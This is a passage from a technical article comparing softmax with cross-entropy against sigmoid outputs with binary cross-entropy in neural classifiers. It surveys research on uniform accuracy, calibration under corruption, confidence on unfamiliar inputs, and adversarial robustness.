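| Cross-entropy | 0 | −0.02 | 5.68 | −0.61 | 0.997 | 0.351 |
| Cross-entropy | 10 | 9.98 | −4.34 | −10.61 | 0.013 | 0.00002 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0 | 3.08 | 4.10 | −5.90 | 0.984 | 0.003 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 10 | 7.49 | 4.03 | −6.71 | 0.983 | 0.001 |

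After training with cross-entropy, every average bias was about 0.018 below its nominal starting value. This offset is probably the mean of the ten random numbers to which Li and colleagues added the starting value. If so, training did not change the average bias, as expected for SGD, because the bias gradients sum to zero. The softmax output for the correct digit is 0.98 in both cross-entropy rows, while the sigmoid output is 0.997 in one and 0.013 in the other.

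With binary cross-entropy, the final biases still varied from 3.08 to 7.49 under SGD, which had apparently not reached the single minimum after 100 passes through the data. With AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, all nine runs ended at 5.24. The SGD runs nevertheless ended with similar logits, because the weights and features offset most of the difference in the biases. In the two binary cross-entropy rows, the average sigmoids sum to about 1.01 and 0.99, as the theory of proper scoring predicts.

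Penalizing the biases does not make the level of cross-entropy logits reflect probability, because the level still depends on the optimizer and the size of the penalty. In a digit classifier whose average bias started at 10, a penalty of 0.0005 reduced it to 0.001 with AdamW but only to 4.10 with SGD. A penalty a hundred times smaller left it at 8.92 with AdamW and 9.89 with SGD.

These experiments vary a shift that is the same for every input, which changes the sigmoid outputs but not the ranking of inputs by maximum logit. Logits from cross-entropy training can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when their absolute values have no fixed meaning.

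### One threshold for all inputs

Ordinary accuracy requires only that the correct class have the largest logit for an input. Li and colleagues define a stricter measure, uniform accuracy, which uses one threshold for every input and every class. An input counts as correct only if its correct logit is above the threshold and no other logit is. Uniform accuracy is the share of inputs that count as correct at the best threshold.

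If a classifier gives three cat pictures the logits (2, 1, 0), (−4, −5, −6) and (6, 5, 4), with the cat logit first, its ordinary accuracy is 100%. A threshold of 1.5 separates the cat logit from the other two in the first picture, as does −4.5 in the second and 5.5 in the third. No single threshold does this for more than one picture, so uniform accuracy, which requires a shared threshold, is 33%. *Rediscovering BCE Loss for Uniform Classification* (2024) derives binary cross-entropy from the requirement that one threshold work for all samples. That threshold appears in the loss as the bias.

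Li and colleagues measured both accuracies on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

| Network | Training loss | Ordinary accuracy | Uniform accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 76.7% | 34.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Binary cross-entropy | 77.1% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Cross-entropy | 78.5% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Binary cross-entropy | 78.9% | 70.5% |
| DenseNet161 | Cross-entropy | 78.6% | 43.6% |
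| DenseNet161 | Binary cross-entropy | 79.2% | 69.1% |

To save time, they started with networks already trained for 90 passes through the training images and fine-tuned them with each loss for another 30. The difference in uniform accuracy is still very large. For ResNet-50 it is 32 points, even though ordinary accuracy is nearly equal.

The gap can also vary with the optimizer and image augmentation used in training. Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 using SGD, with only cropping and flipping of the images, and uniform accuracy was 43.2% with cross-entropy and 63.3% with binary cross-entropy. When they used AdamW and training images that combined several photographs, the figures were 64.4% and 70.0%.

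Uniform accuracy is good evidence that binary cross-entropy puts different inputs' logits on a common scale. It is weak evidence about uncertainty in general, because it measures raw logits, and one can threshold a softmax network's outputs instead. In the example with three cats, a threshold of 0.5 on the softmax outputs accepts only "cat" every time. Uniform accuracy also doesn't measure calibration or how a network handles unfamiliar inputs, although *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage for binary cross-entropy when some test classes are unknown.

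### Why a sigmoid on a softmax-trained network gives no calibrated probability

An ideal network trained with cross-entropy has logits log qₖ + c, where the shift c is the same for every class but can differ between inputs. One trained with binary cross-entropy has logits log(qₖ / (1 − qₖ)). Applying a sigmoid to the binary cross-entropy logits gives qₖ, but applying it to the cross-entropy logits generally does not.

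For the animals with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a shift of zero gives sigmoid outputs of 0.41, 0.17 and 0.09. Choosing c so that "cat" gets the correct 0.7 raises "dog" to 0.40 and "horse" to 0.25. To make every output correct, c would have to equal −log(1 − qₖ) for every class at once, which is possible only if all the classes are equally probable. So even with the best shift for each input, the sigmoid would still give wrong probabilities for a network that had learned the true ones.

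Self-normalization, which Keren and colleagues describe, is one way to fix the shared offset that cross-entropy leaves undetermined in the logits. It adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the square of the logits' log-sum-exp, which pulls the log-sum-exp towards zero. The softmax denominator is then close to one, so exp(zₖ) alone approximates the probability of class k. A sigmoid would still be the wrong function to apply to these logits, because a class with a probability near one has a logit near zero, and its sigmoid is about 0.5.

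One can also fit a curve that maps a logit to how often the classifier is right on held-out data. This can calibrate the output on familiar inputs, but the calibration comes from the held-out labels, not from the sigmoid.

### Binary cross-entropy in practice

With 1,000 classes, every image is a positive example for one sigmoid and a negative example for the other 999. If all the logits start at zero, every sigmoid outputs 0.5, and the gradient is −0.5 for the correct class's logit and 0.5 for each of the others. The first steps of training therefore mostly push all the logits down. The summed sigmoid loss starts at 693, compared with 6.9 for softmax cross-entropy, so settings tuned for one loss may not suit the other.

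A better starting bias avoids most of this. If the scores include biases, setting each to −log 999, or about −6.9, makes every sigmoid start at 0.001, the average class's share of the examples. The loss then starts at 7.9, and the initial gradients match those of cross-entropy with equal logits.

Giving the positive examples more weight also balances the gradients, but it changes what the sigmoids estimate. If positives count nine times as much, a class with a true probability of 0.1 has an ideal output of 0.5. Dividing the output's odds by nine corrects this, so interpreting the outputs as probabilities requires knowing the weights used in training.

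Computing all the logits, as softmax requires, also takes time proportional to the number of classes, so the last layer is slow when there are many. If the user needs to check only one class, a network trained with binary cross-entropy is faster because it needs only that class's logit. Keren and colleagues measured a tenfold speedup with 400,000 classes.

Binary cross-entropy came into use for ImageNet training because the benchmark gives each image a single label, though many images fit more than one. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found that about 29% of the images they re-annotated showed several objects or had a category with synonymous labels. For example, 87% of the images in the "desktop computer" class also showed a monitor. Replacing softmax and cross-entropy with sigmoids and binary cross-entropy raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to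 76.3% in a short training run and from 76.9% to 77.8% in one three times as long.

The sigmoid loss was meant to let the network predict several labels at once, but each training image still had only one label. Because the loss is a proper scoring rule, the ideal sigmoid output for "monitor" is the probability that the annotators chose that label, not the probability that the image contains a monitor. The loss doesn't require the outputs to sum to one, but the ideal outputs still do because each image has a single label.

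*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) also changed the targets. Its recipe uses CutMix and Mixup, which blends two images, and both methods can produce a picture with two labels. With cross-entropy, the two targets are fractions that sum to one. Wightman and colleagues set both to 1 because they reasoned that a person could probably recognize both objects. In networks trained this way, the sigmoid outputs for a mixed image can correctly sum to two, so a sum above one is a less reliable sign of error.

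Wightman and colleagues' best accuracy for a ResNet-50 in their main comparison was 79.85% with binary cross-entropy and 79.31% with cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy reached 79.57% when the targets summed to one, so about half of the gain came from the targets. Repeating one recipe with 100 random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so the total gain is probably real but small. They do not conclude that binary cross-entropy is better when the targets are the same. They also had trouble getting training to converge with SGD and used the LAMB optimizer instead.

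Li and colleagues dispute that binary cross-entropy helps because it suits mixed images, since it also did slightly better in most of their tests without mixing. For example, it raised ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.8% to 93.2%. DeiT III, a 2022 training recipe for image transformers, adopted Wightman and colleagues' approach and also improved ImageNet accuracy. Even so, cross-entropy is still the usual loss for single-label classification in 2026, and binary cross-entropy is standard mainly where an input can have several labels.

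## Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar inputs

A cat-dog classifier with softmax outputs must give an airplane at least 0.5 for one of the animals, because the outputs sum to one and no class stands for "neither". The sum doesn't explain why the classifier's confidence is often near one, since it could give each animal 0.5. Confidence near one requires a large gap between the logits, which the last layer can produce for an unfamiliar input because the logits are linear in the features and have no upper limit. Sigmoid outputs don't have to sum to one, but they can also be near one for an unfamiliar input because their logits are unbounded too.

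### The theorem on ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that softmax confidence approaches one in almost every direction away from the data. Their theorem covers networks made of linear layers and ReLUs, which are units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof has four steps:

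1. For a given input, every ReLU is either on or off. As long as the same ReLUs stay on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula per class, zₖ = vₖ · x + aₖ, where x is the list of input values, such as pixels, and vₖ and aₖ are fixed.
2. A network has a finite number of on-off patterns, and each pattern applies in one convex region of the input space. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again. Multiplying x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line, so it eventually reaches a region that it never leaves.
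3. In that region the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. Unless two classes have identical vₖ, one class has the largest slope vₖ · x for almost every x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax output for that class is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), summed over the other classes. As the leads grow, it tends to one.

For example, leads of 0.5 and 1 give a confidence of 0.51. If the constants aₖ are zero, multiplying the input by 10 raises the confidence to 0.993. Temperature scaling only increases how large the input must be to reach the same confidence. With a temperature of 2, the input must be multiplied by 20 to reach 0.993.

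The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, whereas pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise by α until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for networks trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when the values were back in that range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore cause the problem too, although these came from a deliberate search.

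Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give uniform outputs on noise, including the most confidently classified variants they could find near each noise image. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value for ten classes. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%, but its AUROC for separating them from CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at about 85%. The training did not remove the limit. The median α needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network and stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

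Ulmer and Cinà extended the result to inputs in which only one value is extreme, such as a patient record with one blood measurement far outside the usual range. They proved that, under mild conditions, the network's uncertainty converges to a fixed level as that value grows. The proof covers entropy and other common measures of uncertainty. It also applies to ensembles and to variational methods, which average over networks drawn from an approximate distribution of weights.

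### Long and short feature vectors

Looking only at the last layer makes it easier to compare softmax with sigmoids. If the feature vector h grows by a factor α, the logits become

zₖ = α(wₖ · h) + bₖ

The table shows the largest output for two feature vectors in a three-class network whose biases are all −3. The products wₖ · h are 2, 1 and −3 for vector A, and −1, −2 and −3 for vector B.

| α | A: softmax | A: sigmoid | B: softmax | B: sigmoid |
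|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.047 | 0.333 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.269 | 0.665 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.0003 |

The largest softmax output tends to one for both vectors because it depends only on how far the top class's score exceeds the others. The largest sigmoid output tends to one if any product wₖ · h is positive, and to zero only if all of them are negative. For vector B, softmax therefore assigns a probability approaching one to the least unlikely class, while the sigmoids correctly reject all three classes.

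Vectors like B don't always exist. If the weight vectors of all the classes sum to zero, then for any h

Σₖ (wₖ · h) = (Σₖ wₖ) · h = 0

In the ideal geometry that cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy share, the class weight vectors sum to zero, so their products with any feature vector also sum to zero. Unless every product is zero, at least one is positive, and its sigmoid tends to one as the features grow. A one-vs-all classifier with this geometry therefore also becomes certain.

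With cross-entropy and an ordinary penalty on large weights, the weight vectors sum to zero at any minimum, even if the network has not reached the ideal geometry. For every example, the loss gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, and so do the resulting gradients with respect to the weight vectors. Only the penalty therefore acts on the sum of the weight vectors, and it pulls that sum to zero. With binary cross-entropy, the gradients don't cancel in this way for each example, so a real sigmoid-trained network can have some directions in which every logit falls. However, the loss does not make unfamiliar inputs lie in those directions.

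The limit can also be very far away. With 1,000 classes in the ideal geometry, a feature vector pointing directly away from one class has a cosine of only 1/999 with each of the others. If the weight vectors have length 1 and the biases are −6.9, the feature vector needs a length of about 6,900 before any sigmoid reaches 0.5. Features can also change in directions that have no effect on the last layer's logits. A network with 512 features and ten classes whose weight vectors sum to zero has at least 503 independent directions of this kind.

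As the features shrink toward zero, the logits approach the biases. Softmax then becomes uniform if the biases are equal, and each sigmoid output approaches σ(bₖ). In the digit classifiers that Li and colleagues trained with binary cross-entropy and AdamW, the average bias ended at −5.24 (in the sign convention used here). With zero features and that bias for every class, each sigmoid output would be about 0.005 and each softmax output 0.1. The sigmoid outputs correctly indicate that the input is none of the digits. Softmax would work just as well for ranking inputs here, because its largest output cannot be lower than 0.1 with ten classes. After training with softmax cross-entropy, σ(bₖ) may be high or low for no good reason.

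### Logits that fall with distance

One way to prevent sigmoids from saturating far from the data is to make each logit fall with the distance between the features and a class center μₖ, for example

zₖ = b − ‖h − μₖ‖²

Far from every center, all the logits are very negative and all the sigmoids are near zero. Softmax sees only the differences between logits, and in these the squared length of h cancels:

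zₖ − zⱼ = 2h · (μₖ − μⱼ) − ‖μₖ‖² + ‖μⱼ‖²

The difference between the squared distances from h to two class centers is linear in h. Softmax over negative squared distances is therefore the same as an ordinary softmax layer with weights 2μₖ and biases −‖μₖ‖², where μₖ is the center of class k, and its confidence approaches 1 in the same way. With plain distances instead of squared ones, the difference cannot exceed the distance between the two centers, so softmax confidence levels off.

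Suppose there is one feature, with the cat center at 1, the dog center at −1 and b = 2. The outputs for "cat" are:

| Feature value | Squared distance: softmax | Squared distance: sigmoid | Plain distance: softmax | Plain distance: sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.881 | 0.0009 |

Softmax can give low confidence far from the data if the logits become equal there. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centered on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so every logit is too, and the softmax outputs approach 1/K for K classes. Sigmoids on the same logits would approach 0.5 unless the network had negative biases.

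All these guarantees concern distance in the space where the logits are computed, usually the feature space in a deep network. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, point out that a network may map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. No distance computed from those features can then separate the two images. They also criticize DUQ, which replaces softmax with a score that decays exponentially with distance from each class center. An ambiguous digit between the centers for 1 and 7 can be far from both, so DUQ gives it scores much like those of an unfamiliar input.

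### Why softmax confidence often works anyway

Softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% in common tests. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to how deep networks arrange and select their features.

Trained networks spread the weight vectors of different classes roughly evenly, which leaves a large region between the classes where softmax confidence is low. To test whether this spacing matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three MNIST digits, with the last layer's weights either fixed in one of several arrangements or free to train. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC for distinguishing the digits from Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train.

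Deep networks also filter out whatever does not help to separate the training classes. Unfamiliar inputs usually lack the features that remain, or have them in unusual combinations, so their feature vectors tend to be shorter and less aligned with any class. Shortening a feature vector lowers softmax confidence in the same way as raising the temperature. Pearce and colleagues combine length and alignment in an approximate formula:

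confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−r(1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here r is the length of the feature vector and c is its largest cosine with any class's weights. With ten classes, r = 10 and c = 1 give a confidence of 0.9999. Halving the length lowers it to 0.97, and halving the cosine as well lowers it to 0.70. The same changes would also lower the largest sigmoid output, from 0.993 to 0.5 and then to 0.08 if the weight vectors have length 1 and the biases are −5. So although the filtering effect explains why softmax works better than expected, it is not a reason to prefer softmax to sigmoids.

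Pearce and colleagues tested filtering directly by training a network on 9-by-9-pixel black-and-white digits and then giving it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently all contained traces of the digits. Pearce and colleagues argue that the usual two-dimensional plots of overconfident networks are misleading because such simple inputs leave nothing to filter, and because the easiest way to create an outlier in two dimensions is to scale up a training example. This argument answers the limit theorem well for ordinary photographs, but less well for tables of measurements, where extreme values do occur.

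They also examined why softmax confidence falls short of a perfect AUROC. They trained a ResNet18 on each of five datasets, used the other four as unfamiliar inputs, and compared softmax entropy with a density score, which measures how common an input's features are in the training data. They attributed the part of the shortfall that the density score removed to extrapolation and class ambiguity together, and the rest to overlapping features.

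| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

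Overlap is the larger cause on average, but not for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The estimate for overlap may also be too high, since it includes any errors in the density estimate. Still, the figures suggest that changing the output function can help only to a limited extent. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same features, they have the same logits, so neither softmax nor sigmoids can separate them without a change in the features. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, feature density reached an average AUROC of 100.0% and softmax entropy 99.5%, although the five datasets in that test (among them satellite images, flowers and tissue samples) were very different from one another.

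Other tests give lower results. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of only 69% to 74% against four other image sets. Mukhoti and colleagues found an AUROC of about 51% for softmax entropy on ImageNet-O, and their own density score reached only 59% with the same ResNet-50. But ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the test is unusually hard.

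### The objection from ambiguous inputs

Mukhoti and colleagues object that softmax entropy does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, and that this problem does not show up in most benchmarks because nearly all their familiar images are clear. They built the Dirty-MNIST dataset by combining MNIST with artificial digits that have several plausible labels. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for unfamiliar pictures of clothing ranged from low to high, so it could not distinguish many of them from digits.

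They also prove that a single network can rank inputs in the wrong order. If two inputs have the same total entropy under an ensemble but the members disagree more about one of them, the members' average entropy for that input must be lower. So at least one member is more confident about the input that is less familiar, as measured by the ensemble's disagreement.

This ambiguity matters in practice when a user has to choose which examples to label. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five most uncertain ones from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy never rose much above 50% when they selected by softmax entropy, but reached 70% with 240 labels when they selected by feature density. The difference was smaller on ordinary MNIST, where reaching 90% accuracy took 245 labels with entropy and 160 with density.

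Pearce and colleagues accept that entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. They reply that the average entropy of individual networks should still rise on unfamiliar inputs, and that softmax confidence has an AUROC of 84% even on Dirty-MNIST, compared with about 94% on ordinary MNIST. They add that high training and test accuracy shows that a dataset contains little ambiguity. Both sides are largely right, because they studied different data. Softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs reasonably well when the familiar inputs are clear, but poorly when many of them are ambiguous.

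A digit classifier with a separate sigmoid for each class could in principle distinguish a shirt from an ambiguous digit, because its outputs for the shirt could all be near zero, while those for the digit should still sum to one. But the shirt's features may give one digit a high logit.

Mukhoti and colleagues instead use one network's softmax entropy to measure ambiguity and its feature density to measure unfamiliarity. After training, they fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class's features. They also constrain the network during training so that different inputs keep different features. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN images was 94.4% with softmax entropy and 97.9% with their feature-density score. For CIFAR-100 images, it was 89.4% and 91.3%. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, also includes this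 two-score approach.

More recent evidence also suggests that a classifier can be well calibrated on test data without being more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods on three synthetic two-class datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but none of the four deep learning methods, which included ensembles, was consistently more uncertain where training data were lacking. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond these datasets, and simple synthetic data may contain little for a network to filter out.

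An estimate of a class's probability cannot be both unbiased and cautious when data are scarce. If the only observation so far belongs to class 1, the unbiased estimate of that class's probability is 1, while a cautious estimate that starts from equal odds is 2/3. The cautious estimate's bias prevents certainty when there are almost no data, and it fades as data accumulate. Cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy include no such bias toward uncertainty unless the user adds a penalty or special training examples.

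### Adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs are familiar inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. In 2019, Verma and Swami argued in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* that softmax makes such errors worse because it gives an uncertain output only when the top logits are nearly equal, which holds for only a small fraction of possible logits. They gave each class a string of bits, trained the network to predict the bits, and made each class's probability proportional to how well its string matched the output.

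In the simplest version, each class has its own bit, and the method divides each class's sigmoid by the sum of all the sigmoids. This nearly matches softmax when all the logits are very negative, so the method widens the region of uncertainty only where several logits are high. With longer codes, an attacker has to change more of the outputs, and Verma and Swami reported state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

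Stronger tests contradicted the claim. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the accuracy of Verma and Swami's model on altered CIFAR-10 images from a reported 57% to under 5%. The accuracy of a classifier that picks the nearest class center fell to under 0.5%, so distance-based outputs were no safer. They examined thirteen published defenses, including these two, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them.

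Researchers have continued to propose output codes. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports accuracy on altered images up to 17.4 points higher than Verma and Swami's method, but this is weak evidence because the older method has since failed. It also reports that combining its method with adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data, improves accuracy by about 18 points over adversarial training alone. That is a better comparison, but Tramèr and colleagues did not include this network among the thirteen they tested. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codes from data. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists adversarial training, despite its poor performance, among the few defenses that have kept any advantage against attacks designed specifically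 for them.

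## Experiments that train the same network with both outputs

The most direct way to compare the two outputs is to train one network design twice on the same data, once with softmax and cross-entropy loss and once with sigmoids and binary cross-entropy. The loss affects the features each network learns, so a difference between the two networks may come from training rather than from the output function. Training settings that suit only one of the losses can also make that loss look better than it is.

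### Calibration on corrupted images

Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained four versions of each image classifier, combining softmax or sigmoid outputs with one of two kinds of logit. One kind was the ordinary logit, and the other was the negative distance from the features to a learned center for each class. The classifiers were ResNets and Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with the learning rate and a few other settings tuned by random search.

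The experiments measured calibration on the test images and on corrupted copies. The CIFAR-10 copies have 19 kinds of corruption, such as snow and motion blur, each at five intensities. Corruption makes an image harder to classify without changing its correct label, so a well-calibrated network's confidence should fall along with its accuracy. On both CIFAR datasets, the ordinary one-vs-all network was about as accurate as the softmax network and had a lower expected calibration error under corruption, especially strong corruption. The distance-based one-vs-all network had the lowest calibration error of the four networks.

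On ImageNet, the ordinary one-vs-all network again matched softmax in accuracy and was better calibrated at high intensities, but the distance-based version was less accurate. Padhy and colleagues suspect that class centers are hard to learn with 1,000 classes. Even a batch of 4,096 images contains only about four per class on average, and some classes get fewer.

The experiments also included text from CLINC, a set of requests to a dialogue system that fall into 150 types. A small language model did about equally well with both outputs, reaching 90.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.078 with sigmoids, and 90.2% and 0.079 with softmax. The distance-based one-vs-all version had a lower calibration error, 0.052, but also a lower accuracy, 88.9%.

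A likely reason for the better calibration on corrupted images is that the largest sigmoid is often lower than the softmax output for the same logits. Let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the logits except the largest, z₁. Then

softmax₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + S)

σ(z₁) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + 1)

so the sigmoid is lower whenever S is below 1. Suppose a ten-class network gives a clear photograph a top logit of 5 and every other class −4, and that blurring lowers the top logit to 0. The softmax output falls from 0.999 to 0.86, and the sigmoid from 0.993 to 0.5. Softmax networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted images, so the lower number is usually closer to the truth.

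Padhy and colleagues did not compare their method with temperature scaling, which also lowers confidence. Wójcik and colleagues included it when they tested SLOVA, whose confidence score is the probability that one class applies and no other does. This probability is a product with one factor per class, so it is often too low on familiar inputs. For example, if the top sigmoid output is 0.95 and the nine others are 0.02, the product is 0.79, while softmax on the same logits gives 0.99. SLOVA therefore applies an increasing function to the product. This function is a weighted sum of powers of the product, fitted to held-out data.

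The table shows the expected calibration error of ResNet-20 networks over the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10:

| Method | Median error | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.133 | 0.284 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.140 |
| Distance-based one-vs-all | 0.079 | 0.166 |
| SLOVA | 0.027 | 0.103 |
| Ensemble of softmax networks | 0.024 | 0.107 |

Fitting a single temperature removed most of softmax's median error and left it better calibrated than the distance-based one-vs-all network. SLOVA did even better, but its curve has 20 powers and 20 weights to fit, and Wójcik and colleagues fitted it partly to images of random noise labelled "none". They found no significant difference between SLOVA and temperature scaling when they ranked the methods over all the results of this experiment. Sigmoids therefore seem to be better calibrated than uncorrected softmax, but temperature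 scaling provides much of the same improvement without retraining the network.

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, train sigmoid outputs with binary cross-entropy, then divide each by their sum. This is reasonable for a well-trained network, whose sigmoids already sum to about one on familiar inputs. They took a ResNet-50 already trained by others with softmax on ImageNet and trained it for 50 more passes through the data with each output. The average log loss on the test images was 0.915 with sigmoids and 0.937 with softmax. Two standard deviations across runs were at most 0.005, so the difference is small but unlikely to be chance.

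Their results on CIFAR-100 are mixed. Mucsányi and colleagues combined each output with three methods that replace a single logit per class with a distribution of possible logits:

| Method | Log loss, softmax | Log loss, sigmoids | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.922 | 0.942 | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Heteroscedastic | 0.985 | 0.953 | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| Gaussian process | 0.972 | 1.000 | 77.8% | 78.4% |

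Sigmoids had a lower loss than softmax with only one of the three methods, but with two for a vision transformer on ImageNet. Another S-shaped function, the cumulative normal distribution, had a lower loss than both sigmoids and softmax in all three CIFAR-100 comparisons (0.888, 0.946 and 0.900), so the benefit does not seem to come from the shape of the sigmoid itself.

### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN result

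The largest reported advantage of sigmoids on a standard detection test also comes from Padhy and colleagues. Their AUROCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar images are:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Softmax, distance | One-vs-all | One-vs-all, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
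| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary one-vs-all beats softmax by 19 points on SVHN and by 11 points on CIFAR-100. The two nearly tie when trained on CIFAR-100.

The 19-point gap is probably due mostly to an unusually poor softmax network. For the same pair of datasets, Pearce and colleagues list softmax AUROCs of 89.9% and 91.8% from two earlier papers, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports an average of 88.2%. The one-vs-all network's 89% is about what softmax usually achieves. When the unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-100, *Generative Cross-Entropy* reports 86.1% for softmax, slightly above the one-vs-all network's 84%.

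Results on SVHN also vary a lot between training runs. *Generative Cross-Entropy* reports a standard deviation of 3.2 points for softmax confidence, because in some runs the network labels house numbers as CIFAR-10 objects with high confidence. An AUROC of 0.70 is more than five standard deviations below the average, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, and the training settings may have caused it. Padhy and colleagues report no error bars for these AUROCs. They also describe the CIFAR-10 network inconsistently, as a ResNet-20 in the main text and as the much larger Wide ResNet 28-10 beside the AUROCs.

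The distance-based one-vs-all network is the best calibrated under corruption on the CIFAR datasets and the worst at detection. The formula printed for its confidence at distance d from a class center is 2 / (1 + exp(−d)), which rises from 1 towards 2 as the distance grows. This must be a sign error, because the text requires a confidence of 1 at the center and less further away. The intended formula is presumably

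confidence = 2 / (1 + exp(d))

which gives 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and 0.09 at distance 3.

Padhy and colleagues explain the poor detection by dividing the inputs into familiar images that the network classifies correctly, familiar images that it misclassifies, and unfamiliar images. The distance-based network gives low confidence to many of the familiar images it misclassifies, as well as to unfamiliar images. Low confidence in wrong answers is good for calibration, but it lowers the AUROC, which is calculated as if every familiar image should get high confidence.

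This explanation can account for only part of the problem. The AUROC is an average over correctly and incorrectly classified familiar images, weighted by their shares:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC(correct) + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC(wrong)

If the network classifies 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is typical for such designs, an overall AUROC of 0.62 means that the AUROC for the correctly classified images alone is at most 0.69. It reaches 0.69 only if every mistake scores below every house number, which makes the last term zero. Many house numbers must therefore score higher than correctly classified photographs. Calibration on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure this, because it is computed without house numbers.

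Padhy and colleagues prefer another test, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar images, rejects those below a confidence threshold and measures accuracy on the rest. One-vs-all networks trained on CIFAR-100 did better than softmax over a wide range of thresholds. However, a network can improve its score by lowering its confidence on every image, because a fixed threshold then accepts fewer of them. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold to accept the same number of images. On CLINC, ordinary one-vs-all had trouble at high thresholds even on the test Padhy and colleagues prefer.

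### Lower confidence without a test of ranking

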